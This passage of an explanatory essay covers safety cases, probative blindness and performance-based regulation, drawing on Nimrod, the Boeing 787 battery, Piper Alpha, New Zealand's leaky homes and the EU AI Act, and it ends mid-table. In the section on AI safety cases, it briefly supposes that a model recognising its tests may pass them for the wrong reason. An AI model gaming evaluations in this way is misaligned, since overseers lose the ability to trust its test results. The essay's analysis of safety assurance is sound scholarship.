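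Nobody can write a checklist for every case. A handbook that covers 100 single faults would need another 4,950 checklists to cover every pair. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, that if-then checklists will not be able to cover every state an advanced aircraft can be in, because the number of states is growing. They want to train pilots to adapt, but acknowledge that this ability is hard to teach and measure.

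Flight 1549 is famous because it ended well, so it is weak evidence that adapting usually works. The operators at Three Mile Island also relied on their own judgment when they cut the emergency cooling, but they had misread the situation. The pilots of Flight 1549, by contrast, knew early on that their engines had failed and that they could not reach the speed on the checklist. Letting people depart from a procedure is therefore safest when they can see for themselves that one of its conditions does not hold.

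## How a mismatch goes unnoticed, and how it can be caught

The pilots of Flight 1549 knew from their instruments that their checklist did not fit the situation. Organisations rarely get such a clear signal. After an ontology shift, their staff may keep writing risk assessments, running tests and passing audits. Each completed task makes them more confident, even if none of them could have revealed the new danger.

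### Safety work that cannot reveal a problem

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than its ability to detect real problems justifies. The term describes a particular activity at a particular time, so the same kind of analysis can be informative in one project and blind in the next. A check that nobody carried out does not count, and neither does one whose warning managers understood but did not act on.

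The odds formula for imperfect tests shows how large the error can become. Suppose one design in five is dangerous, and a safety review approves 99% of the safe designs and 97% of the dangerous ones. The odds that an approved design is dangerous are then

1/4 × 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.245

so the share of dangerous designs has fallen only from 20% to 19.7%. A manager who thinks that the review catches half of the dangerous designs will put that share at 11%. After three such reviews, each independent of the others, the manager will believe that 3% of the approved designs are dangerous, when the true figure is 19%.

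Rae and Alexander looked for blind activities in the official reports on four accidents and serious incidents. One was the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people in 2010. Shortly before the explosion, the crew tested whether cement had sealed the well. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and it rose again, a sign that the seal was leaking. The crew attributed the rise to a previously unknown "bladder effect" and repeated the test on a smaller pipe. They accepted the second result although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. A bad result can mean a fault in the system or in the test, and people who already believe the system works tend to blame the test.

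Rae and Alexander think seven conditions encourage blindness, including a strong belief in safety, a shift of purpose from finding dangers to showing compliance, and checks so late in a project that nobody has the time or money to fix the problems they find. Compliance is a tempting goal because showing that somebody carried out an analysis is much easier than showing that the analysis made anything safer.

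These conditions are plausible, but the evidence is limited, and Rae and Alexander present them as cautious hypotheses. They studied only cases that had gone wrong, and the same conditions probably exist in many projects that never have an accident. Blindness is also hard to recognise in advance. Rae and Alexander looked for activities that had left an organisation's beliefs unchanged, but a good test of a safe system does that too. Before any accident, it is more useful to ask which result would have led the organisation to change the design. If nobody can name one, the activity is probably blind.

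In 2012, the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell drew a related distinction between organisations that adopt a policy without carrying it out and organisations that carry out a policy faithfully even though it contributes little to its goal. They called the second case a decoupling of means from ends, and argued that it is becoming more common because outsiders increasingly check whether organisations do what they have promised. Stricter audits can therefore end empty promises and still leave people diligently doing things that don't help.

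### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in the fuselage. The danger had built up through three design changes. The maker fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor company added an air-conditioning unit fed by the duct in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling system in about 1989.

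The Ministry of Defence had a procedure that should have caught this. From 2002 it required a safety case for every military aircraft, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the ministry's Nimrod team drew one up between 2001 and 2005, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes several of its errors:

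| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply the air conditioning |
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the area | The area had neither |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
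| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The statement about engine starts is itself a small example of ontology shift. It was more accurate before the air-conditioning unit was installed, and nobody corrected it afterwards. Any Nimrod crew member could probably have corrected it. But according to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, staff at the aircraft's home base had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

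The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard, the fire risk from the duct, as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left 40% of all hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. The ministry's team later rated it as tolerable. According to Haddon-Cave's review, most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, much as Sir Alfred Chalmers had relied on the clean record of Atlantic liners. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork, and nobody became more worried after H73 was listed.

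Nimrod is a less clear-cut example of Bromley and Powell's separation of means from ends, because some of those involved also broke the rules. The ministry required a safety case and received one, but the document did not make the aircraft safer. However, QinetiQ broke regulations by approving the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were still open. Better enforcement of the existing procedure might well have saved the aircraft.

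But an ordinary audit could easily have missed these failures. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. Similarly, a former railway inspector had told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits "tended to chase paper trails". An auditor who asked only whether the Nimrod had a completed and signed safety case would have found everything in order.

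Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed services write them with the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Rae and Alexander thought the new name would cause confusion, but agreed that how an organisation words its goal affects what its analysts look for. Someone asked to show that an aircraft is safe collects reassuring evidence, but would have to look at the duct if asked how the aircraft might catch fire. It is hard to say whether better safety cases prevent more accidents, because there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out.

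### A rule for one design

A safety case written after 30 years of service comes late. American aviation law has a procedure that deals with novelty before an aircraft enters service. A special condition is a safety rule that the FAA writes for one design because the general rules do not cover a novel feature. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the planned design, and FAA engineers compare it with the existing rules.
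2. If the rules are inadequate or inappropriate because a feature is novel or unusual, the FAA drafts additional requirements. They must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules.
3. The FAA publishes the draft, usually invites comments, and then issues a final version that binds the manufacturer just as a general rule would.
4. The manufacturer proposes tests and analyses to show that the design complies, and carries them out once the FAA has agreed.
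5. If the same feature appears in many designs, the FAA may eventually write the requirements into the general rules.

Something that falls outside a rulebook's categories usually faces fewer requirements. A coding agent, for example, escapes most of the AI Act's duties if it fits none of the Act's demanding classes. But an aircraft feature that the existing rules don't cover gets a rule of its own, and the manufacturer has a reason to point out the novelty early, since a late discovery could delay the whole aircraft.

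In cybersecurity, the procedure has worked over a longer period. The older rules did not cover hacking, because an aircraft's essential systems had little or no connection to networks that outsiders could reach. The Boeing 787's networks were more closely connected, so around the beginning of 2008 the FAA issued special conditions requiring Boeing to protect the aircraft's systems against access by passengers and from outside. It later wrote similar conditions for other designs, and in August 2024 it proposed making such protection a general requirement. The special conditions allowed new designs to be protected before there was a general rule.

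Writing the same condition repeatedly is slow and expensive. In June 2026 the FAA proposed to amend its standards for large aircraft so that manufacturers would need fewer special conditions, exemptions and individual findings that a design is equally safe. The agency expects certification to become cheaper and faster, while safety stays the same or improves.

This makes sense for features that regulators now understand well, and it could leave their engineers more time for truly new ones. But once a general rule covers a feature, that feature no longer counts as novel, so nobody has to ask whether the rule fits the latest version. For example, a rule written for one type of battery might appear to cover a later type that fails in a different way.

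### The battery of the Boeing 787

The 787 was also the first large airliner to use lithium-ion batteries for its main and auxiliary power systems. The FAA recognised the novelty early, so the case is a good test of what special conditions can achieve. In a letter to the agency, the NTSB (2014) described what happened next.

Boeing told the FAA about the batteries in September 2004. The FAA found that its rules did not sufficiently address several ways such batteries could fail, and in October 2007 it published nine special conditions. One required the design to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". This accurately described the danger of thermal runaway, in which a cell gets so hot that its own chemical reactions produce still more heat. The cell may release smoke and flammable liquid, and the failure can then spread to neighbouring cells.

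The mistake was about what could cause it. Boeing and FAA representatives later testified that they had believed only overcharging could lead to an uncontrolled increase. But lithium-ion batteries in phones and laptops were already overheating because of internal short circuits, in which current flows directly between parts of a cell that should be separate. Boeing had considered such short circuits but expected them to cause no more than some smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could remove.

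That expectation rested partly on a November 2006 test in which GS Yuasa, the battery's Japanese maker, drove a steel nail through one cell to create a short circuit. The cell released smoke and the neighbouring cells grew warmer, but the failure did not spread. Boeing therefore left internal short circuits out of the certification tests, and the FAA approved the plan in January 2007, nine months before it published the final special conditions.

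The nail test was a reasonable idea, but it did not closely reproduce conditions on the aircraft. GS Yuasa used a preproduction battery without the electrical grounding it would have on board, and ran the test at a temperature typical of flight instead of the maximum allowed. The NTSB repeated the experiment in 2014. When it tested an ungrounded battery at the maximum temperature of 70°C, the failure spread to every cell. When it tested a grounded battery at about 12°C, the failure stayed in one cell, but a strong current melted the ground wire, and electrical arcs welded the cell's case to the battery's case. Raising the temperature alone would probably have revealed in the original test that the failure could spread.

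The approvals that followed added little new evidence. According to Rae and Alexander, the French company Thales, which designed the power conversion system, used GS Yuasa's figures in its safety analysis, Boeing relied on Thales, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's work. Each organisation was reassured by the earlier approvals, but all of them depended on the same few tests and on the good record of similar batteries in other uses. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service outside aircraft, with no thermal runaways.

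On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. Nine days later another battery failed during an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had estimated that a cell would release smoke or liquid about once in 10 million flight hours. The worldwide fleet had flown less than 52,000. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of such events was

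52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. Two events are too few to measure the true rate precisely, but even a cautious statistical estimate puts it at more than 40 times Boeing's figure.

The NTSB concluded that an internal short circuit had started the Boston fire. It blamed Boeing for not requiring a design that limited the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice this during certification. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the Takamatsu incident, also thought an internal short circuit was the probable cause, but could not establish exactly how it arose. It suggested that people had underestimated the effects of a short circuit because the development test did not properly reproduce the battery's installation on the aircraft.

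### Recognising novelty and understanding danger

The FAA can recognise that a battery is novel by comparing it with existing rules and earlier aircraft. Identifying its dangers requires evidence of how it fails when installed in the aircraft. On the 787, that knowledge was split between Boeing, which knew the aircraft, and its cell supplier, GS Yuasa, which knew a great deal about lithium cells but little about aircraft. The nail test missed the electrical interaction between the cells and the aircraft.

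With the 737 MAX, the process failed at an earlier stage, because nobody singled out the flight-control software for extra scrutiny. A procedure like the special condition might have helped. The 787's special condition was a suitable requirement, but the people who had to show compliance chose tests based on what they already believed, and clearer wording would hardly have changed that. Special conditions therefore need a further step in which someone with no stake in the design asks what else could cause the forbidden event, and the manufacturer tests those causes in realistic conditions.

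Sometimes engineers can protect people without understanding what causes a failure. After the two incidents, the FAA grounded American 787s until Boeing had modified them. Boeing put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. It also changed the battery to make it harder for a failure to spread from cell to cell. The enclosure works whether the first cell fails because of overcharging, a manufacturing defect or something nobody has thought of. In January 2014 a cell vented in a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the failure did not spread through the battery. In the harm model, such a barrier prevents a larger share of accidents from both listed and unlisted hazards, as long as those hazards lead to a fire inside the enclosure.

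### Checking assumptions in use

Boeing's estimate of one event in 10 million hours was an assumption, and each day of airline service tested it. The Boston fire alone was reason enough to reject it, since at that rate the chance of even one event in 52,000 hours would have been about 0.5%. Rather than wait for a fire, it would be better to write down the assumptions a safety argument depends on and watch for earlier signs that they are wrong.

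UL 4600, an American standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, makes this part of the safety case. It calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each attached to a claim in the case. If the vehicle's developers claim that it detects pedestrians in time, they might count how often it detects one late. Crossing the threshold shows that the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. The standard does not prescribe the thresholds, so developers have to choose and justify them.

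Such an indicator can reveal a problem even when nobody has listed its cause. A count of late detections rises whether the cause is a dirty camera, a new kind of scooter or an error in a software update. Ordinary performance figures, such as the average distance between breakdowns, are less useful for this because they are not tied to a particular claim about safety.

The Nimrod's fuel couplings show how an indicator could work. The safety case assumed one leak in a million flying hours, and mechanics were already recording leaks. Suppose that the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, and that the Royal Air Force had agreed on the following arrangement:

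| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Fuel couplings leak no more than once in a million flying hours |
| Indicator | The number of leaks that mechanics record |
| Alarm level | One leak within a year |
| Action | Stop using the hot duct in flight, inspect the couplings on every aircraft and reassess the fire hazard |

If the assumption were correct, the fleet would have 0.01 leaks a year, and the alarm would go off by chance about once a century. The actual rate is one leak a fortnight, or one in 385 flying hours, which is 2,600 times the assumed rate. At that rate, the alarm would go off within two weeks on average. If the assumed rate was meant to apply to each coupling separately, the alarm level would have to be higher. With 300 couplings on each aircraft, for example, the expected number would be three leaks a year, but 26 would still be far too many.

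Haddon-Cave considered an overflow during refuelling the most likely source of the fuel in the accident, and leaking couplings the second most likely. The indicator would not have counted an overflow. But the action could still have prevented the fire, because without a hot duct, fuel from either source would not have met the ignition source that destroyed the aircraft. So when an alarm shows that people have misjudged one part of a system, it makes sense to choose a response that also guards against related mistakes.

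### Where to set the alarm

The Nimrod example is easy because the assumption was so badly wrong. Suppose instead that an automated vehicle's safety case assumes one dangerously late braking event per million kilometres, but the true rate is five. A fleet that drives 100,000 km a month would then average 0.5 events a month instead of the expected 0.1.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms if the assumption is true | Average time to an alarm at the actual rate |
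|---|---|---|
| One event in a month | 10.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Two events in a month | About 18 years | 11 months |

A sensitive alarm wastes effort on false positives, and people may learn to ignore it, but a less sensitive one lets the danger continue for longer. Developers can shorten the delay by counting more frequent events, such as moderately late braking. But this count is also a proxy, and a software update could reduce it without making the dangerous cases any rarer.

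An alarm is also useless if people explain it away. The American space shuttle's original design rules said that the external fuel tank must not shed any debris. Engineers saw large amounts of it on the first flight, so in effect the alarm went off at once. NASA investigated later cases and repeatedly concluded that they did not threaten the flight. Before one mission in 2002, a report put the chance of losing no foam from a particular area of the tank at 99%. Investigators later estimated that a piece from that area came off on about one flight in ten. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, because foam from the same area had damaged its wing during launch.

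The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described this process in an earlier shuttle disaster and called it the normalisation of deviance. Once people have accepted a warning sign several times, they come to expect it on a normal flight. Every safe landing made the next warning easier to dismiss, and a manager who took the foam seriously would have had to contradict earlier reviews.

Agreeing on the action in advance makes this harder, because anyone who wants to continue has to argue for changing a written rule. But an organisation can still raise the threshold after each alarm. Raising the alarm level in response to the Nimrod's leaks, for example, would not have made the aircraft safer. Somebody outside the project should therefore have to approve any change to the rule and record the evidence for it.

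### Safety cases for AI systems that keep changing

AI developers face the same problem, but their systems change faster. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a traditional safety case relies on a design that stays fixed after certification. AI systems keep changing, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when that firm has updated it.

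One response is a dynamic safety case. In Cârlan and colleagues' proposal, which Lee and colleagues build on, software links the case's claims to current measurements, including safety performance indicators. When a measurement changes, the software helps the developer find and revise the claims that depend on it.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to work out a common structure for such safety cases. Each claim should state the conditions under which it holds. The maker of a hiring agent, for example, would claim that the agent ranks applicants fairly for a certain kind of job when it uses a named version of the underlying model and a listed set of tools. They also envisage a tool that updates the safety case after each design change or round of tests, another that lets regulators or auditors check it, and a registry that keeps the approved versions.

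Conditional claims make some changes easy to catch. If the agent gets a new tool, a condition no longer holds, and the maker must revisit the claim before anyone is treated unfairly. But this works only for changes that somebody reports. If the agent's notes gradually lead it to favour graduates of two universities, every listed condition may still hold. An indicator that compares how often applicants from different universities reach the shortlist could reveal this drift, as well as the effect of a model update that the supplier never announced.

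There is still little practical evidence for this approach. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a government system for evaluating tenders, but one example cannot show how often a dynamic safety case would catch a dangerous change. They also find that existing AI safety cases often compare a system with an alternative without setting an explicit threshold. If a safety case claims that an AI system is "no worse" than the human process it replaces, that claim cannot trigger an alarm until someone defines how much worse would be unacceptable.

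Automatic updating could even make probative blindness worse. Suppose a developer's software reruns the same 500 tests on every new version of a model and updates the safety case whenever the model passes. The evidence is always recent, but it never covers dangers the tests leave out, and a model that recognises the tests may pass them for the wrong reason. Rae and Alexander suggest studying ordinary safety work by asking how often it leads to a significant change in design or operation, and the same question would help here. If a safety case has gone through a hundred updates and none has delayed a release or restricted a system's use, the system may be very safe, but its developers should check whether any update could have done either.

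## Rules that state a goal instead of a method

A safety performance indicator can show that a rule no longer fits, but someone still has to rewrite it. Many reformers prefer rules that state the result a maker must achieve and leave the method open, because such rules should need less rewriting. For example, if the British lifeboat rules had required a place for everyone on board instead of setting boat space by tonnage, they would not have needed rewriting as ships grew larger.

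### One ladder under three kinds of rule

Peter May, a political scientist, separates three approaches to regulation. As May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, describes them, prescriptive rules specify materials or methods, while performance-based rules set a threshold of acceptable performance and a way to verify it. Management-based rules require a company to run a process for finding and correcting problems. For ladders, they might look like this:

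| Kind of rule | Requirement | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Each side rail is a single piece of aluminium at least 2 mm thick | Material and dimensions |
| Performance-based | The ladder does not break or slide shut while a person of up to 150 kg uses it | Results of tests or calculations |
| Management-based | The maker works out how the ladder could injure people, controls each danger and investigates accidents | The maker's records and working practices |

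The prescriptive rule would keep even safe telescopic ladders off the market, because their rails are made of several pieces. The performance-based rule allows them and covers the danger that they slide shut. The management-based rule also allows them, but it protects users only if the maker thinks of the locks.

The load test that missed this danger was performance-based, since it did not specify how to build a ladder. But holding 150 kg is only a small part of what makes a ladder safe to climb. A rule that a ladder must never injure its user would cover every danger, but no laboratory could test for that. Rule-writers have to choose something between these two. The closer a rule is to the real goal, the longer it is likely to last, but the more it relies on an inspector's judgment.

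### When to settle the details in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, examined the related choice of whether to decide what the law requires before or after people act. A speed limit sets the maximum speed in advance. If the law instead requires drivers to go at a reasonable speed, a court decides exactly what that means only when it judges a particular driver. Lawyers call such a duty a "standard", which is almost the opposite of a technical standard, so "open-ended duty" is clearer here.

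A detailed rule is expensive to work out, but the authority does this only once. An open-ended duty is cheap to write, but every driver has to work out what is reasonable, and so does every court. Suppose a detailed rule costs F more to write, and an open-ended duty costs s more each time somebody interprets or applies it. The detailed rule is cheaper overall if

n > F/s

where n is the number of cases with similar facts. If F is $900,000 and s is $9,000, the rule pays for itself after 100 cases. With fifty similar designs a year, that takes two years. But if designs change so much that the authority needs a new rule every year, each version serves only fifty cases and costs twice what it saves.

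Open-ended duties therefore suit a fast-changing technology, in which few cases share the same facts. But the calculation assumes that whoever judges a case later can find the right answer in time for it to matter. If it takes ten years to discover that a design is dangerous, its maker may no longer exist. Companies also know their own costs better than a regulator does, so they can exaggerate how much a safer design would cost.

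Kaplow distinguishes the timing of a decision from its level of detail. A rule can make distinctions as fine as a judge's if the authority can foresee them and is willing to work them out. The common criticism that rules cover too much or too little may come from comparing a simple rule with a judge's careful weighing of circumstances. With a new technology, the main difficulty is foreseeing the distinctions a rule should make.

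### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The platform had originally produced oil, and its fire walls could resist burning oil but not an explosion. The fire then burst pipelines that carried gas from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom died from smoke in the accommodation block while waiting for rescue.

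British offshore law at the time consisted largely of detailed requirements for equipment. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that many of these rules prescribed solutions instead of setting objectives. He also found that government inspections had been too superficial to test safety management on the platform. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

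Regulations from 1992 required the operator of each offshore installation to write a safety case. This had to show that the operator had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and had an adequate system for managing safety. For example, people needed a refuge where they could survive fire and smoke until they could leave, but the operator could choose how to provide it, such as with blast walls or a different layout. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, whose specialists decided whether to accept each safety case.

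No fire or explosion on a British offshore installation has since killed nearly as many people, and reported leaks of oil and gas fell considerably after the mid-1990s. The absence of a second Piper Alpha is fairly weak evidence. If such disasters happened once in 20 years on average, the chance of none in the 36 years since Cullen's report would still be

e^(−36/20) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. The fall in leaks is more informative because leaks are common enough to count. But other things changed too. A regulation of 1989, for instance, required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, which is a prescriptive rule aimed at one of the disaster's main causes. And when the Health and Safety Executive inspected about a hundred installations between 2004 and 2007, it found serious shortcomings in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment on many of them.

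The offshore regime probably improved safety, but it had a specialist regulator that examined each safety case. The Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, but nobody examined it critically enough to find its errors.

### How New Zealand's houses lost their defences

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code in January 1993. The building industry had complained about heavy-handed regulation since the late 1970s. Builders could now follow an official "acceptable solution", which inspectors had to accept, or propose an alternative. The local council or a private certifier had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that a building using an alternative would perform as the code required.

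In the following years, a Mediterranean style of house became popular. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes houses with balconies enclosed by cladding, walls of plaster, fibre cement or coated polystyrene over a timber frame, and no eaves. Many of these walls had no gap behind the cladding to let water drain, and from 1995 builders often used untreated timber. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into joints. Trapped water rotted the frames. The official inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) describes substantial rot within two years of construction.

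Nobody had considered the new style and the untreated timber together. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, point out that the industry adopted them at different times and for different reasons, gradually removing several lines of defence. Suppose a house has three: details that keep water out, a gap that drains it, and treated timber that resists rot. If each fails independently in one house in ten, all three fail in one house in a thousand. Removing the gap raises the rate of complete failure to one in a hundred, and removing the treatment as well raises it to one in ten.

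The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes had failed, with a range from 22,000 to 89,000. It put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about NZ$269,000 per home.

### Inspectors without a measure

In September 2002 the responsible minister, George Hawkins, said it was good news that no code-compliant building had yet been found to leak, according to Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002). The trade magazine Building Today has also published the view that no leaky building complied with the code.

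A rule that states a goal keeps compliance and safety closer together, almost by definition. The code required walls to keep out water that could damage the building, so a house with rotting walls could not comply, even if it had a certificate. Under the ladder's load test, the certificate was correct, but the buyer was wrong to conclude that the ladder was safe. Under a goal-based rule, the certificate itself may be wrong, which leaves the owner of the house no better off than the ladder's buyer.

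Hunn and colleagues found several reasons why inspectors certified so many bad walls. Unlike most of the code's provisions, those on moisture and durability had no measurable criteria, so inspectors concentrated on areas with detailed figures, such as structure. For new cladding they relied on product appraisals and suppliers' statements, often without further scrutiny. The appraisals tended to cover single products, but the leaks usually came from how builders joined several together. The law required no inspections during construction, and some councils judged their staff by how many permits they issued and how fast.

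The stated goal was also too narrow. The moisture clause was meant to protect people from illness or injury, but in an addendum, Hunn and colleagues wrote that they thought it should also have covered the building's durability. May adds that developers could choose where to build and whether to use a council or a private certifier. This led councils and certifiers to compete by lowering their standards for approval.

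The performance-based approach itself is less clearly to blame. May points out that similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive rules. He thinks New Zealand would have had the problem under its old rules too, but would very likely have dealt with it before it became a crisis. Layton put the net cost of the reform at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values, far below the headline figure, and calculated that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset it. The lower estimate is a useful correction, but the calculation shows only how large the gain had to be, and nobody has established that it occurred.

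A rule that makes builders responsible for results also depends on their being able to pay for bad ones. Many of the companies had closed, so councils bore much of the cost. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, whose systemic defects were discovered in 2024. The price of a unit fell from about NZ$850,000 to NZ$420,000, but the ten-year legal limit on claims had already passed.

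### Guidance becomes the new checklist

A builder who knows only the goal still has to guess what an inspector will accept. Even before the crisis, many New Zealand builders relied on the official guidance for this. One clause listed sealants as an acceptable way to weatherproof joints, and the industry widely treated this as the minimum standard, whatever the rest of the wall was like.

The government responded to the crisis with more guidance, announcing in December 2003 that timber frames behind certain claddings should be treated. Scoop's *Treated Timber Changes* puts the expected cost at around NZ$500 for an average house. Ignoring inflation and the delay before a repair, treatment would pay for itself if it prevented one average repair in about 540 houses. Good Returns' *New 'leaky homes' standards not mandatory* (2003) reported that the new requirements were not mandatory because builders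 could still propose an alternative. A new Building Act in 2004 moved further towards prescription.

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's current guidance on moisture, *E2 External Moisture Acceptable Solution E2/AS1* (2025), is more than 190 pages long. It specifies flashings, parapets, decks and many kinds of cladding for timber-framed buildings up to three storeys and ten metres high. Following it is formally only one way to meet the code. But a builder who departs from it has to prove that the alternative works, and an inspector who accepts the alternative may have to defend that decision in court, so both have good reasons to follow the document.

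The old categories have thus returned in a safer form. A builder who uses a wall that the guidance does not describe cannot rely on the guidance to comply, and has to show separately that the wall meets the goal. This requirement is similar to the special condition in aviation, and both depend on somebody who can judge the evidence.

American meat inspection had trouble with this kind of rule after 1997, when a management-based system required plants to identify where contamination could occur and control it. According to May, inspectors used to examining carcasses by sight and smell now had to assess these plans, and many lacked the necessary training in microbiology. One ConAgra plant had repeated problems from January 2001, but inspectors did not act. In the summer of 2002, after an outbreak of E. coli, the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat.

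### Technology neutrality in the AI Act

European lawmakers take a similar approach, called technology neutrality. The law regulates what a technology does and how people use it, without requiring or favouring a particular design. The EU adopted this principle for telecommunications in 2002, and those rules continued to work fairly well as networks changed.

The AI Act largely follows this approach. For example, high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical details. The same requirement can therefore apply to a hiring tool whether it uses a neural network or draws logical conclusions from stored expert knowledge. Standards bodies have technical expertise and can revise a standard without waiting for a parliament.

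The main argument against strict neutrality is that some dangers depend on the technology itself. Large general-purpose models can acquire abilities their developers did not plan, and they might do harm across many uses. France, Germany and Italy opposed the separate tier of duties that legislators added for these models, arguing that the Act should regulate applications, not the technology. But without those duties, the law would have covered less of what mattered. A technology-specific provision can help a law last if it widens what the law covers.

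Neutrality can also be used to argue for opposite things. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the Act's broad definition of AI violated neutrality because it covered simple systems as well as machine learning that nobody can interpret. Limiting the law to uninterpretable machine learning would have made it more technology-specific.

Critics also object to who fills in the details. Standards bodies may decide how much worse a hiring tool can acceptably perform for one group of applicants than for another. This is partly a political question, but they may settle it with little public oversight and strong influence from industry. Companies also supply much of the information about risks, and may have reasons to under-report them. The Act's duty to manage risks covers those "reasonably foreseeable", so its general wording offers limited help with a danger nobody expected.

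Defenders can fairly reply that a parliament would struggle to write good accuracy requirements for every type of system. But New Zealand's experience suggests that until the detailed standards exist, verifying that a system's accuracy is "appropriate" will be about as hard as verifying that a wall satisfies an inspector "on reasonable grounds".

### When nobody can measure the goal

Goal-based rules still work when the method changes only if someone can tell whether the goal has been met. For American meat plants, researchers had enough data on Salmonella to set enforceable limits for different foods. They lacked comparable data on E. coli, so inspectors mainly checked that plants ran the tests, rather than enforcing a limit on the results.

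Officials are sometimes reluctant to state the goal precisely. May cites a survey in which only 20% of the officials who helped write American building codes were comfortable specifying an acceptable number of deaths. A code can avoid the number by requiring "reasonable" protection from fire, but then the engineers who assess each building largely decide what counts as reasonable.

Rare disasters create a different difficulty. Suppose a reactor must have no more than one major accident in 10,000 years of operation. To show this from experience alone with 95% confidence, operators would need about

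−ln(0.05) × 10,000 ≈ 30,000

reactor-years without such an accident. A hundred reactors would take 300 years to accumulate them, and the designs would have to stay the same throughout. Regulators therefore use calculated risks and indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, which are proxies again and can lose their connection with danger when the design changes.

A measure that worked for older systems may also not work for a new one. For software that sorts X-ray images, accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly, which doctors can check against later diagnoses. An AI agent that spends weeks negotiating with suppliers doesn't produce a set of answers that can be marked right or wrong. An accuracy requirement could still apply to the agent, but its provider and the regulator would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

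## Review clauses and delegated powers in law

Lawmakers who cannot yet define an error for an AI agent can arrange for someone to revise the law later. A review clause requires an authority to examine a law by a set date. The European Commission can use a delegated act to change limited parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure.

Such a law can follow an ontology shift only if somebody observes that the rules no longer fit, something triggers a revision, someone with the necessary power amends the text, and the authorities learn from the result. The delays add up. If reviews begin every R years, a mismatch that appears at a random moment waits R/2 years on average for the next one. Suppose the review takes a year and the amendment another. The average delay is then

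R/2 + 1 + 1

or four years with a four-year cycle and two and a half with a yearly one. Reviewing four times as often removes less than half of the delay.

### Eight European laws on paper

Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, examined how well eight EU laws on digital technology provide for their own revision. The laws, all adopted between 2022 and 2024, include the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Chips Act. Schrepel assessed each one using 14 questions, in four groups that roughly match the steps above.

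| Step | What the survey looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Duties to collect data, in real time and in a form that computers can process | About three quarters of the laws require some data collection, two require machine-readable reports, and one requires real-time access, for very large platforms only |
| Trigger | A timetable, defined indicators, a duty to act | Most laws set reviews every three to five years, but only the Chips Act and the AI Act define indicators |
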